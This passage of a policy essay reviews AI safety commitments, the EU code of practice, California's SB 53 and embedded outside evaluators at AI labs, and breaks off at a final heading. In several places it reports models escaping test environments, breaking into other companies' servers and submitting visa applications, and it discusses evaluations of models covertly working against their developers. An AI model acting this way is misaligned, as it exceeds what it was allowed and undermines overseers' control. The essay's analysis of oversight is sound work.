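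A framework had to identify the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not do so. Keeping this promise could be extremely expensive, but every company chose its own thresholds, so two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different conclusions and both keep their promises.

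The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They were supposed to give more detail to trusted parties, including their home governments. No one was assigned to check whether companies used the exception honestly, and the text set no penalty for a breach.

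The pledge required companies to publish a framework by a set date, so outsiders could at least count how many had done so. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks. At most 12 of the 20 signatories were therefore on time, and one of those, Elon Musk's company xAI, had published only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published versions of theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge could have prompted at most nine frameworks from the other 17 signatories.

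The count excludes private compliance, which is fair here because the companies had promised to publish. It is also a poor measure of quality, because a careful framework and a thin one count equally.

Several companies later weakened or qualified their published pledges. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to announce any such change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not show beforehand that its safeguards were adequate, and replaced it with a narrower one. It argued that a developer that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead.

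This argument may be correct, and it is better for a company to openly withdraw a promise it would not keep than to quietly break it. But competition was already fierce when companies made these promises, and a commitment that lasts only until rivals catch up does little to constrain a company. Critics could compare the old and new versions line by line because both were public, but they had no way to make the company keep the old one.

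### The accord of September 2026

The third pledge followed a series of accidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had escaped their test environments. On 29 September, executives met President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the agreement to journalists before it was released. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short.

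Trump then posted the text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on his social network, Truth Social. It is one page long, with a second page for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed with Trump. Four were chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, are not on the list.

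webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the document. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
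2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

If a model under test breaks into another company's server, the monitoring should detect it, the internal team should find out why the controls failed, the auditor should judge whether the repair is adequate, and the board committee should hear from all of them. The accord doesn't require any of them to tell the server's owner, the government or the public. In that respect it calls for less openness than the 2023 commitments, which included public reports. The signatories nevertheless declared that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology.

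The layers still have value because a board committee that has received a written warning cannot easily claim later that it did not know. An outside auditor may also notice things that employees are reluctant to raise, though how much auditors can see and publish depends on their arrangements with each company.

The accord does not define what counts as an adequate control or an independent auditor. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that this leaves companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves important questions open.

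The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, though publishing the accord does not open those meetings to anyone else. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, in which case legislators may start from standards that the six companies wrote together.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" is the more accurate description, since the accord creates no legal duty. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it, despite Johnson's talk of consequences. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and doubted that outsiders could do the job, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these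 models". By then, his administration was reviewing models under its unpublished testing framework.

A moral duty can still influence people. The executives signed in their own names, so a breach would reflect on them personally as well as on their companies. However, they may leave. The signatories and the government also already disagree about how much responsibility the companies have accepted, and the one-page text can support both readings. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

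Publishing a moral promise could also give it some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has used this power against firms that broke published promises about privacy. It might treat a false statement about safety audits the same way. A secret promise could not support such a case, because customers would never have relied on it. But Duball noticed that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, and left out the Commission.

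### Deadlines for December and January

The accord had no dates, but on 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the list that the White House published that evening. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it owns. The last column below is an assessment of what the public could check if the companies did only what they agreed to.

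| Deadline | Promise | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
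| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Only if the company reports the meeting |

The dates are an improvement, because by New Year's Day journalists can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. But the companies have agreed to a deadline for hiring auditors, not for finishing an audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as writing that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, so a company that never holds it can say it tried. The minimum standards are also internal, so a company could meet that deadline with a weak standard of its own.

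The task force might become the body that checks on them. In October, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that it had taken its first "action" after an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Two days later, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had formally adopted its charter. Officials can evidently respond quickly to an incident, but this one involved a government department, so they could see it for themselves. They would find it much harder to notice a company that neglected its internal controls without causing an incident.

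### Has publicity made companies keep their word?

Outsiders can check a company's conduct against a public pledge and object if they think the company has broken it. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the safety report that it appeared to have promised in 2023 and again in Seoul. Google considered the release experimental and had planned to publish a report when the model became generally available. It published a short report about a week after the article, two months before general availability. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

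Criticism probably led Google to publish that report sooner, but it did not settle what counts as a release. Google also gave up little by complying, since the model was already on the market and publishing a report would not remove it. The episode does not show that public pressure could make a company give up a profitable launch.

In its draft framework, xAI promised to publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline in May 2025, a watchdog group and journalists pointed this out, and it published the revised framework in August. But xAI had meanwhile signed the safety chapter of the European code of practice, which requires a framework, so European law may have had more effect than the public criticism.

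Both breaches involved a missing document, which anyone can notice, but outsiders usually learn from staff whether a company tested a model properly. On the day of the accord, according to both Basu and Duball, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems. The newspaper had seen company emails. OpenAI's promises about testing and security had been public for three years, but the public had not learned of the warnings from them.

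The lawsuit that followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face also shows the limits of a pledge. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's law on unauthorised computer access, which a court can enforce, unlike a promise to work towards sharing information.

Scorecards may strengthen public pressure over time. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that ranks telecommunications and technology companies on their respect for users' rights. Interviews with companies and campaigners, together with the index's internal records, suggested that it gave social movements clear and newsworthy information they could use. There is no comparable evidence for AI pledges, because nobody has repeated the 2023 scoring to see whether low-ranked companies improved. Even if they did, they might have raised their scores only by publishing more about what they were already doing, without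 making any model safer.

Publicity may explain part of the vague wording, since a company that expects readers to hold it to its words has a reason to commit to little. But the signatories in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks by a public deadline, and 12 of them did. They were vaguest about how much risk they would tolerate, which was also the question they understood least. In 2023, companies with very different products had to sign the same text, which tends to make the language general whether or not the text is public.

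The secret testing framework is apparently vague too, so publication cannot be the only cause of vague wording. Comparing drafts of the 2026 accord with the final text would show whether the executives removed firmer language once they knew the accord would be published. Neither the White House nor the companies have released those drafts.

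## The European code of practice: public drafts and confidential safety reports

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, like the pledges to the White House, but it is meant to help companies obey a law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It sets out these duties in a few lines, and the code, published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. A developer can sign the code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

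The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the safety rules, which matter most for frontier models. They published successive drafts for comment, but developers submit most of the required documentation to a regulator in confidence.

### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office, the European Commission unit that acts as regulator, appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and a public consultation drew nearly 430 submissions. Developers also had their own workshops, including one on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft appeared.

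The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and invited written comments on each. The Basel Committee also consults on drafts, but the chairs of the code released theirs at an earlier stage of the work. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was deliberately short on detail and listed questions the chairs had not settled, such as what should count as a systemic risk. Participants had two weeks to respond.

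The final four months were less open. No public draft appeared between March and July, so outsiders could not see the order of late changes or what prompted them. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote at the end of June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

### The complaint about privileged access

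Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had made a similar complaint in April after interviewing insiders and obtaining confidential lobbying papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, organisers invited developers to dedicated workshops with the chairs, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. About 350 other organisations could not attend these workshops. In their own meetings, they submitted questions in advance through an online platform and voted for the ones they wanted answered. They could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or post comments.

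Insiders also told the campaigners that participants never received minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a commitment to circulate them. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. One participant said officials told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for developers. A better defence would be that developers know which tests are feasible, so the chairs needed to question them at length. This justifies holding the workshops but not withholding the minutes, since the organisers could have removed any trade secrets before publishing them.

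Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints could be accurate, since developers were a small minority of participants but had much better access to the chairs.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. In June 2025 the two groups took this to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. A consultant who condenses hundreds of submissions can affect which arguments the chairs notice,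 but there is no public evidence that the consultants slanted the summaries.

### Four provisions, before and after

Because the drafts are public, anyone can check what happened to a particular rule.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of six risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Not one of the four compulsory risks, but an example to consider when looking for others |
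| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Independent testing, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find a qualified tester |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near misses, "without undue delay" | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days; no separate duty to report near misses |
| Publication | Safety frameworks and model reports, with some redactions | Summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks |

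The evidence of lobbying is strongest for the risk of discrimination. In December 2024 the second draft divided risks into compulsory and optional ones and kept discrimination compulsory. Google and Microsoft then sent papers to EU governments arguing, in identical wording, that it should be optional. The third draft made it optional in March. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the drafts were weakening the Act, as ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported. The final text still leaves discrimination off the compulsory list, although signatories must draw on it as an example when listing further risks.

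The order of events fits the campaigners' account, and the identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated. But the papers show only what the companies asked for. The chairs also had a legal reason to make the change, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can discriminate too. The same definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights, though, so the chairs could have defended either choice. They also removed the automation of AI research as a separate compulsory risk, covering part of it under "loss of control", and the campaigners do not attribute that change to lobbying. The chairs may have just wanted a shorter list.

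The change to outside testing is harder to interpret. The chairs had already asked in the first draft when such testing would be unnecessary and how to allow for the immaturity of the testing industry. One participant from a non-profit told the campaigners that technology companies had resisted external evaluation. A position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, objected to provisions "inconsistent with ecosystem readiness", which may refer to a shortage of testers. The exemptions may be what the companies wanted, but they also address a question the chairs had raised themselves.

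The final text is also stricter than the first draft in some respects. Testers must be financially independent of the developer and have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most kinds of test. A developer may not store or analyse what testers type without the testers' permission, and if it uses no outside tester, it must justify this to the AI Office. Companies seeking only lighter rules are unlikely to have asked for these requirements.

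The public record does not show who wanted the publication duty narrowed. In November, the chairs had asked how burdensome publication would be and when it might increase risk. At least one participant opposed the narrowing, since CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft undermined transparency. The campaigners' report does not connect the narrower duty to any company, though minutes of the developers' workshops might.

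The drafts show what changed and roughly when, but not why. Even so, outsiders know much less about the American testing framework. The drafts can also mislead a reader who looks only for weakened rules, because the rule on incidents gained firm deadlines when it stopped covering near misses. As with Basel II, testing properly for capture would require a full record of requests, including those made in the developers' workshops.

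Developers also had influence outside private meetings, because they could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told the campaigners that without these companies the code would be "a joke", so the chairs had to give them enough to get their signatures. Publishing the minutes of every meeting would have exposed that pressure but not removed it. The Act does limit what companies can achieve by refusing. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has to comply with the Act.

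### What goes to the AI Office and what the public gets

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, the company's general method for managing risk | Full text within five business days of the company approving it | A summary, if necessary |
| Report on each model | Full text by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim version | A summary, if necessary |
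| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, updates at least every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | Nothing required |
| Detailed records of design, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing required |

The model report is the most revealing of these documents. The developer must explain in it why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it has allowed and what would make that judgement invalid. The developer must also include all the test results needed to understand the risks, describe its safeguards and their limitations, and outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It may redact the report only if national security law requires it to. That exception could become significant for American developers, since the US government now uses classified tests for hacking ability.

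The AI Office can partly check the developer's account, because each report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If one output in ten revealed a problem, five samples would include such an output only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), but 50 samples would do so more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should when a result is important. The developer draws the samples, so the check works only if it picks them at random.

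There are good reasons to keep much of this from the public. A thief could use a description of how a company guards its model weights, and a competitor could use its six-month plan. EU law obliges the AI Office to protect such information. These reasons do not explain why even a summary is required only when "necessary", which the developer judges first. Nor do they justify secrecy about how many incidents developers report or how often they miss deadlines.

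Confidentiality is also supposed to make the reports more candid, but the AI Office, which receives them, can fine the developers who write them. Banks that give figures to the Basel Committee know that supervisors are not allowed to use them for their own purposes, but developers have no such assurance. Samwald and colleagues tried to reassure developers by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but company lawyers will still check every draft for legal risk.

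The first draft contained a partial remedy: it required a company to send the AI Office the same report it used to decide whether to release the model. The final rules on model reports have no such requirement, so a company could base its decision on a blunt internal memo and send the AI Office a more cautiously worded report. The company must keep track of its key decisions and provide that information on request, but officials first have to suspect that there is relevant information to request.

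### California publishes more and collects less

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, makes publication the default, whereas the European code requires it only when necessary. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but PolicyRisk notes that they must explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

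Some information still goes only to the government. Under California's *SB 53*, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger. These incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

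From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. The Frontier Model Forum does not publish such totals for the information companies share voluntarily. The report's value will depend on how heavily the state aggregates the information. As at the Forum, details may identify the company, while a bare count would reveal little about severity. Legislators could still use a count to ask why a year of widely publicised accidents had produced, say, only two reports.

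They might get that answer for an innocent reason, because California defines a critical incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. A model breaking into another company's server without hurting anyone may not qualify. The European code requires a report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is hurt.

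The two systems partly fill each other's gaps. Europeans can read the frameworks that California makes developers publish, and the AI Office receives test results that California does not collect. But neither system gives the public the full evidence for a company's claim that a model is safe enough to release.

### The Commission's first cases

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, order recalls and fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales. For models already on the market before August 2025, these powers start on 2 August 2027. Unlike an institute that relies on voluntary access, the Commission can require a company to answer and penalise false or incomplete answers.

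The code's first serious test concerns the accidents of summer 2026: OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and tests in which Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

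Both companies had signed the code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. Yet in October the Commission was still asking for more detail about what had happened and whether the attacks had hit any organisation based in the EU. The companies may have filed thin reports on time, or they may have thought they had no duty to file. Bloomberg's account, as Stanciuc relays it, is consistent with either. The public learned of the accidents from the companies' announcements, not from the AI Office's files.

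The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both accidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. OpenAI's break-in happened in July, before the Commission's powers began, which could give the company another argument against a fine.

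The dispute over research matters beyond these two cases. Samwald and colleagues wrote the safety chapter to cover a model's entire life, including development before release. If the Act does not cover that development, a signatory's promise to report accidents during testing has no legal force, and the AI Office will learn of them only if the company chooses to report them. Testing is also when a company handles its most capable and least understood models.

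If the Act does apply, filing with a regulator avoids the main weakness of voluntary secrecy, because the company no longer decides alone whether anyone outside learns of a problem. But the regulator must still notice when a report omits something. A fine of €600 million deters a company only if it thinks the regulator might find out, and the regulator will learn of some omissions only from employees, outside testers or victims.

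Outsiders also have to trust the Commission to use its powers, and it is under pressure not to. The US government wrote to it in April 2025 to object to the code, and the Trump administration has criticised European digital rules for years. If the Commission drops the two cases without explanation, outsiders will not know whether the reason was weak evidence, the research exemption or US pressure. It could reduce that doubt by publishing its reasons for closing a case, without releasing any company's file.

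## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A regulator who receives a confidential report cannot easily tell what the developer left out, but an evaluator with a desk in the developer's office and a login to its systems has a better chance. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators roughly this kind of access. His rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since made agreements with several evaluators. These evaluators study how a company trains its models and uses them internally, and then publish their conclusions, whereas government institutes mostly test finished models before release.

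### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

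A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Two of them have described their terms in some detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
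| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
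| What the company may keep out of the report | Set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |

METR's brief at Anthropic is the widest. OpenAI agreed on a narrower subject with each partner. Apollo Research, for example, will assess four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developer's control. METR will look for unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, and can set its own priorities only within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good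 Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks like contract work.

A narrow scope makes it easier to finish a careful study in a few weeks, but it also lets the company decide which of its practices nobody will examine. An evaluator who agrees to check whether a monitoring system catches deceptive models may do so thoroughly and never learn that managers ignored the system's warnings.

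Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Transluce also says its own access is not comparable to that. It can send only people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what it got and how any refusals affected its conclusions, so a company that refuses a reasonable request will at least have to explain why.

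Neither METR nor Transluce takes money from the company it is assessing, though the companies supply resources for the work, such as computing power or free use of their models. This is stricter than OpenAI's general policy in 2025, when it offered to pay all its outside assessors, though never on condition of a particular result. METR is funded by donations and refuses them from AI companies and their employees. According to METR, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need developers' fees to survive. It still needs developers to give it access, and its donors presumably value it partly because it has that access.

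The OpenAI pilots have scheduled end dates. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 after their pilot, but they have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while negotiating for the second. Transluce's list of terms does not cover what happens if OpenAI wants to end the pilot early.

### Redaction, delay and veto

Until recently, OpenAI could stop outside evaluators from publishing a report. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing. As late as June 2026, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had previously said that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions of an earlier evaluation, but that the company had the legal right to block any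 conclusions that depended on non-public information. Such a veto can influence a report even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may leave out whatever they expect the company to strike.

Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports. It can still require redactions within set categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

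METR's first big report after that announcement shows how much a company can still remove. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

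The public can check little of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which went far beyond the categories of redaction it had announced three weeks earlier. The work began before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, since rivals would want a list of what accelerates AI research, but a sceptic would need the same evidence to dispute METR's estimate. METR published a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss.

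OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Suppose an employee mentions over lunch that her team skipped a safety test. Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone, but it can look for records that independently establish it or ask OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. It may also make employees more candid, since a stray remark alone will not end up in a public report. But if no records show that the test was skipped, OpenAI can keep the employee's account from the public by declining to confirm it.

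The restriction on Transluce is more serious. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can publish results only for released models. The accidents of summer 2026 happened during testing, when models are not yet public, so the results Transluce must withhold may be the ones people most need.

Transluce will still give its complete findings, including those results, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes there. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's non-profit parent, the committee has twice formally requested that a model be delayed, although outsiders know little about when or why. The committee is better placed than most readers of a public report to make OpenAI act, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, so outsiders have to trust it much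 as they have to trust the company.

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. A short delay makes sense if a report describes a flaw that the company has not yet fixed. A delay past the model's launch would do more harm, because the report could no longer affect the decision to release it.

### Has confidential access produced bad news?

In October 2026 METR, which had access to material the public could not see, reported that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. Supporters of confidential access hope for this outcome, in which outsiders publish a conclusion that embarrasses the company and the company changes its practice.

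The episode was a rather easy test, though, of whether evaluators can make a company do something it dislikes. OpenAI had strong reasons to want better monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face, and it might have made the change anyway. The exercise also lasted only three weeks and came before the November agreements. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the monitoring, which could show how well the wider system works.

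METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic too. In May, METR (2026) said that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR later updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

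That second review depended on having both versions of the company's report. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate but misleading, and an outsider could have discovered this only by reading the private version. The European code leaves room for a similar gap between a developer's internal assessment and its report to the regulator.

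General news outlets reported the wider finding about Anthropic's speed the same day, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic may not have minded, because METR's estimate supported an argument Amodei had already made. In September he had called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. The arrangement would face a much harder test if evaluators found that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell, and none of these reports contained such a finding.

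### What happened to examiners who worked inside banks

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the resident examiners whom American regulators place inside the largest banks. Day to day, both sit among the employees, read internal documents and try to spot trouble before it harms the public.

Bank examiners and METR have nearly opposite powers. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its conduct. She has a legal right to see the books, and the bank cannot throw her out, but her findings are confidential and even the bank generally may not publish them. METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic but cannot order the company to do anything. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

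Bank examiners can become too close to the banks they supervise, even when they have legal powers. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Staff told him that their colleagues deferred too much to banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. One said she saw regulatory capture set in within weeks of starting the job.

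Two years after Beim's report, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and later said her superiors had pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that the finding was the reason. She sued and lost without a trial. She had also secretly recorded meetings, and in 2014 journalists published excerpts in which examiners discussed how gently to raise a concern with the bank. This is one disputed case, but the recordings fit what Beim's interviewees had described, and the examiners did not know the public would hear them.

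The evidence is mixed on whether examiners are lenient because they hope to get a job at a bank, as people often claim. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private employers in periods of tougher enforcement. This doesn't fit well with the idea that banks mainly reward leniency. Banks may instead pay for people who understand strict rules, which would give examiners a reason to be demanding.

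To remedy this, regulators move lead examiners to a different bank, commonly after about five years. Federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. After the Segarra recordings appeared, the Federal Reserve reviewed whether examiners' dissenting views were reaching senior officials. These measures do not guarantee firm action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. Because the findings were secret, depositors could not react to them.

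AI evaluators can use some of these remedies. OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Rotation will be harder, because few people have the skills and many of them know each other. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Moving an evaluator from Anthropic to OpenAI does little about friendships that span the whole field. Short assignments like Transluce's give evaluators less time to form new loyalties, but also less time to learn how the company really works.

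### Dependence on goodwill

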